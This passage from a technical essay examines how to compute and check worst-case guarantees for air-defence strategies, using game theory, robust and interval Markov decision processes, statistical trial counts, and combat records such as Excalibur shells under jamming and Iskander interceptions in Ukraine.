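Air-defence records have gaps of this kind. Most drones in the records may have been shot down at the first attempt, leaving little evidence about what a drone does when it survives. Suppose the defender trusts the prior for the first shot and ignores it for the second. The gun fires by optics, and if it misses it draws from the 40/60 mix. Under the prior it succeeds with probability

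0.72 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.888,

and its guarantee is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. Optics twice had 0.896 and 0.64. By giving up 0.008 under the prior, the defender raises the guarantee by 0.12. The exchange is so favourable because a miss has already lowered the probability of jamming to 0.57, where optics is barely better than the mix.

### Games too large to solve in advance

All these methods compute a complete strategy before play begins. Games of realistic size are often too large for that, so programs look a few moves ahead and estimate what will happen afterwards.

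Milec, Kubíček and Lisý brought restricted Nash responses to such programs with a method they first posted in 2021 and presented at a conference in 2024. The method uses the opponent model for the moves it examines and assumes perfect play beyond them. They found that the usual techniques for restarting a calculation in mid-game can overestimate or underestimate exploitability when the player deliberately takes risks. Their solution keeps every earlier stage of the game in the calculation, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the game's length. They consider this practical for poker but not for a long game such as Stratego.

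In a small poker game, the method often gained more than twice as much as the best risk-free strategy, and its exploitability stayed close to zero. At p = 0.5, the bound allows exploitability as large as the gain, but the measured exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. These results used exact estimates of later play. When the estimates contained errors and the opponent was already close to optimal, exploitability sometimes exceeded the gain.

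A search that assumes perfect play beyond its horizon also misses the opponent's later mistakes. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý demonstrate this with a version of Battleships that has four squares and one single-square ship. The opponent always fires at the top-left square last, so a player who hides the ship there always wins. The earlier method won only 25% of games when it searched one or two moves ahead, and found the winning placement when it searched three. Their 2025 method won every game at every depth, because it plays out the rest of the game using the opponent model instead of assuming perfect play.

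The improvement has a drawback for anyone who needs a guarantee, because beyond the horizon the method lets the worst-case opponent choose only from a short list of strategies. The method is proven to find a true restricted Nash response only if the list contains every strategy a sensible opponent might use, which means about 10²⁵ entries for a modest Battleships board. In the poker game, with two strategies on the list, the method could not find an unexploitable strategy. A verifier who receives a worst-case figure from such a program needs to know which enemy strategies were on the list.

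### Attacker types at Los Angeles airport

Poker programs can play millions of hands to test a prior, but the designers of ARMOR, a security program for Los Angeles International Airport, had no comparable way to test one. Airport police began using ARMOR in August 2007 to decide where to set up vehicle checkpoints, and in November they extended it to patrols with dogs. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the model as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The police commit to a random schedule, and an attacker observes it over time before choosing a target.

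The police do not know who the attacker is, so the program uses a prior over types. One example gives a 20% probability to a well-financed terrorist and 80% to an amateur. Each type has its own payoffs. The program chooses the probability x(i) of each deployment i to maximise

Σ over types l of p(l) × Σ over i of x(i) R(l, i, j(l)),

where p(l) is the probability of type l, R is the reward to the police, and j(l) is the target that type l prefers once it knows the schedule.

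This prior is less risky than the one in the gun example because it assigns probabilities only to the attacker's type and leaves each type free to choose its target. The model already accounts for whatever an attacker could gain by studying the schedule. The result still depends on the payoffs assigned to each type, and the model would not cover an attacker with unexpected aims.

Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with schedules that gave every option equal probability. In a case with one checkpoint and two attacker types, whose probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9, ARMOR's expected reward was −1.72 and the uniform schedule's was −2.11. The advantage was larger for dog patrols. On one Friday in the test data, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR scored 1.37, while six teams scheduled uniformly scored −1.47.

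The team also varied the prior. The optimal schedule for two checkpoints stayed the same as the probability of one attacker type rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and changed only when one type became certain. The police therefore didn't need to settle whether the right figure was 20% or 40%. Such a check takes little effort, and it would warn users if a gun's best mode changed at a particular rate of jamming.

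These comparisons all take place inside the model. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports evidence from outside it. In laboratory games, volunteers tried to steal treasure from pirates who guarded it on different schedules, and ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform ones in every condition tested. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers differ from terrorists.

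There was less operational evidence. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but "not conclusive", because nobody knows how many weapons the checkpoints missed or how many attacks they deterred. Switching the system off on alternate days would give a better comparison, but the researchers consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst.

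So the evaluation supports ARMOR over the police's previous practice of using one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order. It does not test the prior over attacker types, and there were almost certainly too few attacks to test it.

### An enemy that pretends

An enemy can also mislead a defender who updates a prior. Suppose the gun can see which countermeasure the drone used against the first shot. Under the prior over types this settles the matter, since a drone that jammed once will jam again. The best response is to start with optics, then use optics again after jamming and radar after smoke. It promises

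0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.94 = 0.956,

better than anything the gun could do without seeing the countermeasure. But a drone that carries both devices can use smoke first and then jam. The gun misses with probability 0.6, concludes that it faces a smoke drone, switches to radar and succeeds with probability 0.3. Its overall chance is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it had ignored what it saw and used optics again, its chance against this drone would have been 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88.

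An enemy can also deceive the gun over a whole campaign. Suppose the analysts start, as before, with counts of four for jamming and one for smoke, and the enemy sends 20 cheap drones that jam. The counts become 24 and 1, and the gun relies on optics. If the enemy then sends smoke drones at the targets it cares about, the gun will keep using optics, at a success rate of 0.4 per shot, until 24 smoke drones have attacked.

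Li and Huang tested a defence against this in their poker games. Their program detects habits that differ from equilibrium play by more than chance would explain, and computes a restricted response to them. Before using that response, it calculates the exploitability of the complete strategy in the full game and rejects the strategy if the result exceeds a preset limit. This check does not use the opponent model, so a mistake in the model can reduce winnings but cannot push the worst expected loss over the limit.

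One test opponent first showed an obvious weakness, waited for the program to exploit it and then switched to the most damaging reply. With a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, the program lost an average of 0.009. Without a budget, it lost 1.25. The researchers audited 36,000 hands against hostile opponents in all three games they tried and found none that breached the limit.

This caution reduced the program's winnings. Against 24 flawed opponents, it gained an average of 0.209 chips a hand, whereas a player with perfect knowledge could have gained 1.169. Small, widespread flaws were the hardest to confirm. Of 12 opponents with such flaws, the program exploited one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about a thousand observations to establish that an opponent does something 28% of the time rather than 10%. A base that sees a few drones a week would need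 years to collect that much evidence, and the enemy would probably have changed its equipment by then.

Poker also differs from air defence in that winnings can offset losses. Milec and colleagues mention an approach by Ganzfried and Sandholm in which a player tracks how much it has won from the opponent's mistakes and risks no more than that. The approach is safe only if gains can offset losses, and shooting down twenty decoys does not make up for one drone reaching a fuel depot.

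### How much exploitability is too much

The bound on restricted Nash responses also works in reverse. If a strategy gains G when the prior is right and loses E in the worst case, it beats the worst-case strategy on average only if the probability that the enemy follows the prior is above E / (E + G). For the two-shot gun that sees only hits and misses:

| Strategy | Result under the prior | Guarantee | Exploitability | Trust needed to justify it |
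|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix for both shots | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 | none |
| Optics, then random mix | 0.888 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 62.5% |
| Optics for both shots | 0.896 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 78% |

The last row should be compared with the row above it, which makes it less attractive. Going from the second strategy to the third gains only 0.008 and risks another 0.12. That makes sense only if the defender is about 94% sure that the enemy follows the prior, and intelligence about a secret enemy rarely justifies that much confidence.

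Even a well-supported prior shouldn't justify giving up the whole guarantee. The approving officials can prevent this by setting the lowest acceptable guarantee before they see any estimate of the enemy's habits. The value of the game minus that minimum is the budget for exploitability. If they require 0.75 over two shots, the budget is 0.84 − 0.75 = 0.09. Optics followed by the mix stays within this budget. Optics twice exceeds it, although its result under the prior, 0.896, is the highest in the table. If a verifier reported only that result, the officials couldn't tell that the budget had been exceeded.

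## Ranges in place of exact probabilities

The calculations so far have treated the gun's four success probabilities as exact, but trials only produce estimates. If radar beats jamming 25% of the time and the model uses 30%, a guarantee computed from the model may be too high. An engineer can instead enter a range, such as 25% to 35%, and compute a guarantee that holds for every value in it. A range is a weaker claim than a prior because it doesn't specify which values are more likely.

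### Nature as an extra player

An MDP with uncertain probabilities is called a *robust MDP*. For each state and action it has an *uncertainty set*, a set of probability distributions over next states, any of which might be the true one. If the set consists of a range for each probability, the model is an *interval MDP*. The solver looks for the strategy σ with the best worst case,

max over σ of min over P of Pr(σ, P),

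where P runs through every choice of distributions that the sets allow. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973, although the field has been active only since the mid-2000s.

Researchers usually describe the minimum as the move of an imaginary player called *nature*, who picks the distributions that are worst for the decision-maker. A guarantee that holds for these distributions also holds for the true probabilities, as long as they lie in the ranges.

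With several possible outcomes, nature can't simply set each probability to its lowest value, because the total has to be 1. Suppose a long-range shot can end in three ways:

| Outcome | Range | Value of the next state | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone gets through | 0.1–0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Drone circles back | 0.2–0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Drone is down | 0.4–0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |

The program starts every outcome at the bottom of its range, which uses 0.7 of the probability. It then gives the remaining 0.3 to the worst outcomes first. "Gets through" takes 0.2, which brings it to the top of its range, and "circles back" takes the last 0.1. The shot is now worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.55, compared with 0.65 at the midpoints. Most of the computation is sorting the outcomes by value, so this step is fast even with many outcomes.

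The guarantee is only as reliable as the ranges. If a trial procedure produces ranges that contain all the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, the resulting guarantee is correct at least 95% of the time. Grand-Clément sets the proof of this as an exercise.

### One update step

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends the method to games in which two players choose simultaneously. In an *interval concurrent stochastic game*, every transition probability has a lower and an upper bound, and nature picks the values within those bounds. He and Parker added the extension to PRISM-games.

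To see one update, give each of the gun's four success probabilities a margin of 0.05 either way. The program first solves nature's problem for every *joint action*, meaning a pair of choices by the gun and the drone. A last shot has only two outcomes, so nature picks the lowest success probability each time. The program then puts the results in a matrix:

| | Enemy jams | Enemy uses smoke |
|---|---|---|
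| Radar | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Optics | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Finally, it solves the matrix with the same linear program. The best mix is still 40% radar and 60% optics, and the guarantee drops from 0.60 to 0.55. For the first of two shots, the program repeats the procedure with 0.55 as the value of a miss. The value for radar against jamming, for instance, becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.6625. The two-shot guarantee is 0.7975, down from 0.84.

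The mix stays the same only because all four margins are equal. If the engineers had tested optics against smoke less thoroughly and could only place the probability between 0.25 and 0.55, the gun would use radar about 45% of the time and guarantee a probability of about 0.52.

A loss of four percentage points per drone compounds when a base faces many drones. The chance of stopping ten in a row falls from about 0.17 to 0.10. With the most favourable values in the ranges, it would be about 0.27. Assuming the worst case is reasonable here because an error in the estimate would affect all ten engagements. For example, if the radar's performance was overestimated in trials, the estimate would be too high for every drone.

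### Why nature can join the enemy

In a zero-sum game, nature and the enemy both try to minimize the defender's probability of success, so He and Parker merge them into one player. They insert an extra state after every joint action, where the merged player picks a distribution from the uncertainty set. The set contains infinitely many distributions, but the worst one is always at a corner, so a finite list of choices is enough. The result is an ordinary concurrent game with the same value, which PRISM-games could already solve. The program doesn't have to build the extra states, because it can solve nature's problem separately for each joint action.

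Merging them also suits a secretive enemy, which probably knows its jammer's true strength better than the defender does. The guarantee holds even if the enemy knows every exact probability and plans accordingly.

The order of moves between gun and drone changed the one-shot guarantee from 0.4 to 0.8, but nature's place in the order makes no difference. If nature moves last, it lowers the cell that the players have chosen, and if it moves first, it can lower all four cells, including the one they are about to choose. He and Parker prove that the two orders give the same value in every zero-sum game of this kind. Their program uses the version in which nature moves first, so it doesn't have to solve nature's problem again for every pair of strategies.

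The argument fails when the players have separate aims, as in the border example, because probabilities that hurt one player may help the other. He and Parker therefore make nature a third player that minimises the sum of the payoffs. They also require a *robust equilibrium*, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, whatever the probabilities within the ranges. Such an equilibrium may not exist. If a player can take either of two routes and the ranges for their success probabilities overlap, some values make the first route better and others the second, so neither route is best for every value. One of the robot benchmarks had no robust equilibrium.

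### How much a small error costs

He and Parker tested the method on the benchmark games of Kwiatkowska and colleagues. They replaced every probability other than 0 and 1 with a range extending a small amount ε, usually 0.01, on either side. The table shows results for three kinds of game in which the defender maximises a probability.

| Game | Exact probabilities | With ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Radio under jamming, 6 time slots | 0.84 | 0.80 |
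| Radio under jamming, 12 time slots | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Robot crossing a 4 × 4 grid in 4 moves | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Robot crossing an 8 × 8 grid in 8 moves | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Robot crossing a 12 × 12 grid in 12 moves | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Shared data channel, 2.2 million states (ε = 1/257) | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The radio figures are the probability of getting at least half the messages through. For the robot, an error of one percentage point in each probability lowers the result by ten points over 12 moves, because nature can make every move slightly worse and the losses add up along the route. In long engagements, the final answer may therefore be far less accurate than the individual probabilities, even if each is known to within 0.01.

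The ranges add little to the time needed to solve zero-sum games. He and Parker report times within a factor of two of those for ordinary games, although one of their jamming cases slightly exceeded that, rising from 1.4 to 2.9 seconds. A cost calculation on a version of the data-channel model, again with 2.2 million states, took 71 minutes with ranges and 78 without. Each sweep takes more work with ranges, but the values settled in fewer sweeps.

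The slowdown is much greater in games where the players have separate aims. For two robots on a 12 × 12 grid, the running time rose from 9 seconds to 48 minutes, partly because the program has to check every candidate equilibrium against all the allowed probabilities.

For games without a deadline, the program still uses the usual stopping rule, which He and Parker acknowledge doesn't bound the error. *Stopping criteria for value iteration on concurrent stochastic reachability and safety games* presents a form of value iteration that keeps bounds on the true value. This method should in principle work here too, because the merged game is an ordinary concurrent game.

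### Which side nature takes in the cost results

In the intrusion-detection game, the defender wants the lowest total damage it can guarantee. Using ranges should never reduce that figure, because a hostile nature could always keep the original probabilities. But over 25 rounds the published figure falls from 14.58 with exact probabilities to 14.23 with ranges. Every other cost in the tables that changes also falls, so the results for minimised costs need to be read with care.

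The likely explanation is that the algorithm always moves probability towards the next states with the lowest values. That hurts a player maximising a probability or a reward but helps one minimising a cost. He and Parker set out their theory for a maximising player and don't mention reversing the direction for costs. I therefore read 14.23 as a favourable case until somebody shows otherwise. Reporting it as the worst case would then understate the damage.

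To check that the solver assumes the worst case for the defender, an engineer can solve a small model twice, first with narrow ranges and then with wider ones that contain them. If the defender's guaranteed result improves with the wider ranges, the solver is wrongly choosing probabilities that favor the defender.

### When the unknowns are connected

The calculation lets nature choose each probability independently of the others. Researchers call such uncertainty sets *rectangular*, because two independent ranges form a rectangle when plotted against each other. He and Parker use the strictest version, in which the sets are independent across all states and joint actions.

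Unknown probabilities are often linked. Suppose the engineers don't know how high the drones will fly. A high drone is easier for radar to separate from ground clutter, which raises both radar probabilities by up to 0.05, but it is harder to see, which lowers both optics probabilities by the same amount. Flying low has the opposite effect. Each of the four probabilities still has a margin of 0.05, but they can't all be at their lowest at once. The 40/60 mix now guarantees 0.59, because one sensor's gain offsets most of the other's loss. If the ranges were treated as independent, the tool would report 0.55, which no altitude can produce.

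When the estimates are connected, the order of moves can matter again. Suppose the engineers are sure that at most one of their four estimates is 0.05 too high, but don't know which one. If nature must pick the faulty estimate before the gun chooses its mix, the gun can adjust to it and guarantee about 0.58. If nature and the drone choose after learning the mix, they can combine the faulty estimate with the matching countermeasure and hold the gun to 0.57. In practice, the engineers must set the mix without knowing which estimate is wrong, so they should claim a guarantee of only 0.57.

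Researchers accept rectangular sets mainly because the alternatives are hard to compute. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that without any such assumption, finding the worst case of even a single fixed strategy is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. (NP-hard problems are those for which computer scientists expect no algorithm that is fast in every case.)

Grand-Clément proves that computing the worst case can be NP-hard when the probabilities at different places are linked. In the proof, nature moves a token around a network, and the player, who has no decisions to make, earns a point whenever the token is at the starting place. The places are linked because the probabilities of moving into each one must also add up to 1. Nature then keeps the player's score lowest by sending the token on a tour that visits every other place exactly once before it returns, if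 the network allows one. Computing the worst case therefore reveals whether such a tour exists, which is a known NP-hard problem.

Several compromises lie in between. A set can be independent across states but link the actions within each state, or it can make all the probabilities depend on a few shared factors, such as altitude. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance* lists both as ways to avoid overly cautious strategies while keeping the calculation efficient. Grand-Clément also covers sets that cap the number of wrong estimates.

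Ordinary statistical estimation often produces connected sets. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives the example of a joint confidence region, which covers several estimates together and can exclude the case where all of them take their worst values at once. The standard methods do not handle such regions. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) presents ways to learn models with one decision-maker whose probabilities share parameters, implemented as an extension of PRISM. An engineer who used this extension for the altitude problem would first have to fix the drone's behaviour, because an MDP allows only one decision-maker.

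### One of several hidden models

Some unknowns stay the same for a whole engagement. Suppose intelligence reports say that a new enemy drone has either a metal airframe in camouflage paint or a plastic one in a bright colour. Radar stops the metal drone with probability 0.9 and optics with probability 0.1. For the plastic drone it is the other way round. The drone carries no countermeasures, and the gun has two shots but can't tell which airframe it faces. The guarantee depends on how much freedom the model gives nature:

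| What nature may do | Gun's best strategy | Guarantee over two shots |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the airframe after each choice of sensor | either sensor, twice | 0.19 |
| Pick a new airframe before each shot | toss a coin for each shot | 0.75 |
| Pick one airframe at the start | each sensor once | 0.91 |

Treating the ranges of 0.1 to 0.9 as independent gives the 0.19. A drone can't change its airframe in flight, so 0.91 is the right answer. An approving authority that saw only the 0.19 might reject a good gun. Grand-Clément relates the kind of uncertainty in the top row to turn-based games and the kind in the middle row to concurrent games.

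The middle row would be right if the enemy could change the drone's appearance between shots, for instance by switching on a device that mimics metal. But the appearance would then be one of the enemy's actions.

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for problems like the one in the bottom row. A *POMDP*, or partially observable MDP, is an MDP whose decision-maker sees only part of the state. In a hidden-model POMDP, the true environment is one of a finite list of candidates. Nature picks the worst one at the start and can't change it. Galesloot and colleagues say the usual independent sets may be too conservative because they let the environment change completely at every step.

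Their program starts with some strategy and finds the candidate against which it does worst. It adjusts the strategy to do slightly better against that candidate, finds the new worst one, and repeats until time runs out. The strategy has limited memory, which it can use to identify the candidate it faces.

In one small test, an agent crosses a grid in a strong wind, with an obstacle in one of three places. Each strategy tuned to one place hit the obstacle at least once on average when it was in at least one of the other two. The robust strategy had at most about a 2% chance of hitting the obstacle, wherever it was. In larger tests, the program handled more than 100,000 candidates by exploiting what they had in common.

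The program may miss the best strategy, but it computes the returned strategy's worst case over the entire list. This worst case is a true lower bound, which is what a verifier needs. A follow-up, *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses neural networks to search for strategies and judges them by the same worst case.

These methods still model only one decision-maker. They could handle the two airframes, but not a drone that also chooses freely between jamming and smoke. That would require a game with hidden information, and *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) noted that researchers had done much less work on such games than on POMDPs.

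### Events that may be impossible

He and Parker require every transition in an interval game to be either excluded or given a lower bound above zero. An engineer can enter "between 0.01 and 0.05" but not "between 0 and 0.05", so a range can't express doubt about whether a transition is possible. In the gun example, if radar stops a smoke drone with probability 0.9 and the margin is 0.1, the probability of a miss ranges from 0 to 0.2, which the definition forbids.

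The rule keeps the calculation manageable because every allowed set of probabilities allows the same moves. Without it, a tiny change in a probability can cause a large change in the answer. Suppose a drone circles until a gun hits it, and the gun hits with probability h on each pass. With unlimited passes, the probability that the gun eventually hits is 1 if h is one in a million, but 0 if h is zero.

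An engineer who doubts that the gun can reach the drone at all shouldn't enter a tiny positive lower bound just because the program requires one. Without a deadline, the tool could correctly report a guaranteed success probability of 1 from that bound. A deadline removes most of this danger. With 20 passes, a one-in-a-million chance per pass gives a guarantee of about 0.00002, which is clearly too low to count as success.

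Hidden-model methods are more flexible here because the candidate models can differ in which states are reachable. For example, the engineer can list one model in which the gun reaches the drone and another in which it doesn't.

### Countermeasures that are not in the model

Ranges describe what happens after the listed actions. They don't add any actions to the list. Suppose the drone arrives with a laser that blinds the optical sensor, so that optics succeeds with probability 0.05 and radar with 0.9. A gun using the 40/60 mix stops it with probability

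0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39,

far below the robust guarantee of 0.55. The laser needs a column of its own. With that column in the original table, the gun would use radar about 56% of the time and guarantee about 0.52.

The engineer could have covered the laser by extending the existing range for optics against smoke down to 0.05. But nobody who had measured 0.4 when testing the sensor in smoke would enter that range without already having something like a laser in mind.

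Learning the ranges from data doesn't solve the problem either. A later paper by He and Parker, *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), describes an algorithm that samples runs of a game, keeps a set of plausible distributions for each joint action and narrows the sets as it learns. Every relevant combination of state and actions must be reached with at least some minimum probability, and halving that probability doubles the bound on the number of runs. An engineer who controls both sides in a simulator can try every listed combination, but can't collect field data on a countermeasure that the enemy is saving for the first day of a war.

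## Numbers from trials, combat records and expert judgement

The probability ranges in an interval game need to be based on evidence, which can come from trials, combat records or experts. Which source is useful depends on what the probability describes.

### Four kinds of probability

| Kind | In the gun example | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical noise | wind pushes a shell off course, smoke drifts | trials, physics |
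| The defender's own reliability | the gun misfires, the optical sensor breaks | trials, maintenance records |
| The enemy's capability | the jammer's power, whether the drone carries a laser | captured equipment, combat records, intelligence |
| The enemy's decisions | whether the drone jams or releases smoke | past conduct |

The enemy's decisions need separate treatment because the enemy can change them if it learns of the defender's estimate. The other three kinds describe facts that stay the same whatever the defender believes, at least until the enemy changes its equipment.

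A single number in a model often combines figures from different kinds of sources. Suppose the 0.3 for radar against jamming is the product of the probabilities that the gun works when needed (0.98), that the radar keeps track of the drone through the jamming (0.35), and that a shot based on a good track hits (0.875). Range crews can measure the first and last of these as often as the budget allows, but the tracking figure depends on the enemy's jammer, which they don't have, so they test against a stand-in. If the real jammer is stronger and the radar keeps track only 15% of the time, radar succeeds with probability 0.13. The gun that uses radar for 40% of its shots then stops a jamming drone with probability 0.53, rather than the 0.60 the verifier calculated.

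Listing the factors separately lets an engineer see that the tracking figure needs more evidence. Someone who sees only the 0.3 may assume that it comes entirely from trials.

### How many trials a number needs

Suppose officials want evidence that a gun succeeds at least 99% of the time, and the gun succeeds in all of its n trials. If its true success probability were 0.99, the chance of such a run would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance has to be at most 5%:

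0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The gun therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. A gun with a success probability below 0.99 would pass this test less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that a gun that passes has a 95% probability of being good enough.

The test can also reject good guns. One with a true success probability of 0.999 has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Officials can allow one failure if they require 473 trials, but they have to choose the rule before testing starts, because extending the test only after seeing a failure makes a bad gun more likely to pass.

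Most numbers in the gun's table are far below 0.99, so the engineer needs an estimate with a margin of error. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 provides one. If p is the true probability and f is the share of successes in n independent trials, then

Pr(|f − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

A margin ε of 0.05 with a 5% chance of error requires at least 738 trials, since ln 40 / 0.005 ≈ 737.8.

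| What the trials should show, at 95% confidence | Trials |
|---|---|
| Success probability at least 0.90, no failures | 29 |
| At least 0.95, no failures | 59 |
| At least 0.99, no failures | 299 |
| At least 0.99, one failure allowed | 473 |
| Any probability to within 0.05 | 738 |
| Any probability to within 0.01 | 18,445 |

Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it holds for every value of p. The normal approximation requires about 385 trials for a margin of 0.05 when p is 0.5, and fewer when p is close to 0 or 1.

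The gun's table has four entries, and the guarantee fails if any of them is badly wrong. To have 95% confidence in all four margins at once, the engineer can allow each a 1.25% chance of error. The 0.05 margins that lowered the one-shot guarantee from 0.60 to 0.55 then require 1,016 trials per entry, or 4,064 in total. With 30 trials per entry, the margins would grow to 0.29 and the guarantee would drop to 0.31, even if the observed success rates matched the table exactly.

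All these figures hold only for the countermeasure tested. A gun's 299 successes in a row against smoke are not evidence that it will work against lasers, and 738 trials against a weak jammer don't measure its success against a strong one. More trials reduce sampling error but cannot correct for a test countermeasure that poorly represents the enemy's. Adding the laser as a third countermeasure creates two new entries and raises the total to 6,582 trials. These trials are useful only if the engineers know what kind of laser to build.

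The formulas also assume independent trials. A hundred shots on one clear afternoon, with the same crew and radar settings, are less informative than a hundred shots spread over a year.

### What civil aviation can measure

Civil aviation has better data on how other aircraft behave. ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers computed this advice by solving an MDP in which the other aircraft's vertical movements are partly random, then tested it on large numbers of simulated encounters. The simulations used models that researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from recorded radar tracks of US air traffic, which show how often aircraft turn, climb and descend.

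In this setting, it is reasonable to treat the other pilot's behaviour as probabilistic. Airline pilots don't study the model to find manoeuvres it handles badly, so past tracks are a fair guide to future flights. The designers can also check the model against new recordings.

Even so, the averages hid some problems. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues used a theorem prover to work out when advice is certain to keep two aircraft apart, as long as the pilot follows it within stated limits. They compared these conditions with the advice in a version of ACAS X then under development, and found encounters in which the advice was unsafe. An optimiser that weighs collisions against needless alarms can accept a bad result in a very unlikely encounter, but a worst-case proof has to cover that encounter too.

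The 2015 proof still restricted how the other aircraft could move. In 2022 Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer modelled the problem as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions, and proved conditions under which the protected aircraft can always avoid a collision. Their proof uses only limits on what the aircraft can physically do, so it doesn't require radar recordings.

A weapons engineer can copy the worst-case half of this work if intelligence supplies the physical limits of the unknown enemy's drones, but not the statistical half, because nobody has years of representative recordings of them. Engineers do have combat records, but some of these show success rates changing within months.

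### Guided shells under Russian jamming

The sharpest fall was in the hit rate of Excalibur, a satellite-guided US artillery shell. Researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 of the shells that Ukrainian crews fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The share of confirmed hits dropped from a high of 55% to 7% in July and 6% in August, according to Online.ua's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*. The cost of each hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million.

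Confidential Ukrainian assessments describe a similar decline. A Washington Post story republished in the Sun Journal reports that the success rate fell below 10% before Ukraine's military stopped using the shells. TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming* adds that the evaluation, which relied on direct visual observation, found an early rate above 50% and attributed the decline to Russian GPS jamming. The two sets of figures may share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

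Jamming may not explain the whole drop. Someone has to see a hit to confirm it, so the confirmed share would also fall if crews had fewer drones to observe with. Gunners may also have chosen harder targets as the war went on. But these effects alone would have to be very large to cut the rate to a ninth of its peak, whereas jamming interferes with the signal the shell steers by. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* reports that leaked US documents indicated problems with GPS-guided bombs too.

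If the hit rate had been constant, 3,000 shells would have been enough to measure it to within about 0.025. A verifier who allowed a margin of 0.05 around the 55% would have used a range from 0.50 to 0.60, but within months the true rate would have been around a tenth of that. GPS jamming was a well-known countermeasure, so the buyers could have seen the risk before the first shell was fired by using a model that included jamming as an enemy action, with the shell's hit probability measured under strong jamming.

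### Iskander missiles over Ukraine

Ukraine's interception rate for Russian ballistic missiles fell from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September, according to a Financial Times analysis of Ukrainian Air Force data reported in The Independent's *Russia ‘using deadly new missile upgrade’ to bypass Ukraine’s Patriot air defence* (2025). Officials said the missiles now follow a normal path and then dive steeply, which makes them hard for US-made Patriot interceptors to hit.

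Other counts give a less tidy picture. The German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung put the August rate at 44%. RUSI's *Iskander*, an analysis from the London defence think tank, uses data compiled by the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk:

| Period in 2025 | Missiles launched | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to the start of summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
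| 1–24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

The first two rows cover the Iskander-M and the similar North Korean KN-23, while the October row covers only the Iskander-M. On these figures, the defence did unusually well in the summer and by October was back to roughly its spring level. A verifier who looked only at August and September would see a collapse in the defence's performance.

The samples are also small. Even if every missile were an independent trial, 78 launches would be enough to estimate the interception rate only to within about 0.15. The outcomes are far from independent, because Ukraine tends to stop either most of an attack or none of it. In the summer, six engagements accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions, and Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of the 50 attacks.

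Longer records show the same pattern. Between September 2022 and 24 October 2025, Ukraine intercepted 227 of 939 Iskander and Kinzhal missiles, or 24%, and in 273 of 345 attacks it intercepted none. If each missile had independently faced a 24% chance of interception, Ukraine would have intercepted nothing in 76% of single-missile attacks and in a smaller share of larger ones. The actual share across all attacks was 79%. A model therefore cannot treat 24% as a fixed probability of intercepting each missile.

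Location explains much of this, because Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries and many of the missiles targeted places with no defence against them. A model would need to include the presence of a battery in its state, and use one success probability for defended targets and another for the rest. When RUSI narrowed the data to places known to have had a Patriot launcher, it still found a downward trend from around 2024. That supports the view that Russia improved something, though the monthly figures vary too much to date the improvement precisely.

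What Russia changed is uncertain. RUSI considers three explanations:

- *A steeper path.* A missile that falls from higher up arrives faster. The force available for turning grows with the square of speed, so a missile at twice the speed can turn with four times the force. The cost is a shorter range, which would fit Russia's recent attacks on targets nearer its territory. But Patriot's most advanced interceptor has hit faster missiles than the Iskander in tests.
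- *Better decoys.* The Iskander can release six of them. New software could help them deceive the interceptor's radar, which would match reports of a software upgrade, but there is no direct evidence.
- *Larger coordinated attacks.* RUSI finds this unconvincing, because Ukraine has faced such attacks since the war began and, on some readings of the data, intercepts more Iskanders when Russia fires many at once.

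The War Zone's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* notes that it is not publicly known which Patriot interceptors had difficulty. A shortage of interceptors could also lower the interception rate without any change to the missiles. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reported an improvement in November.

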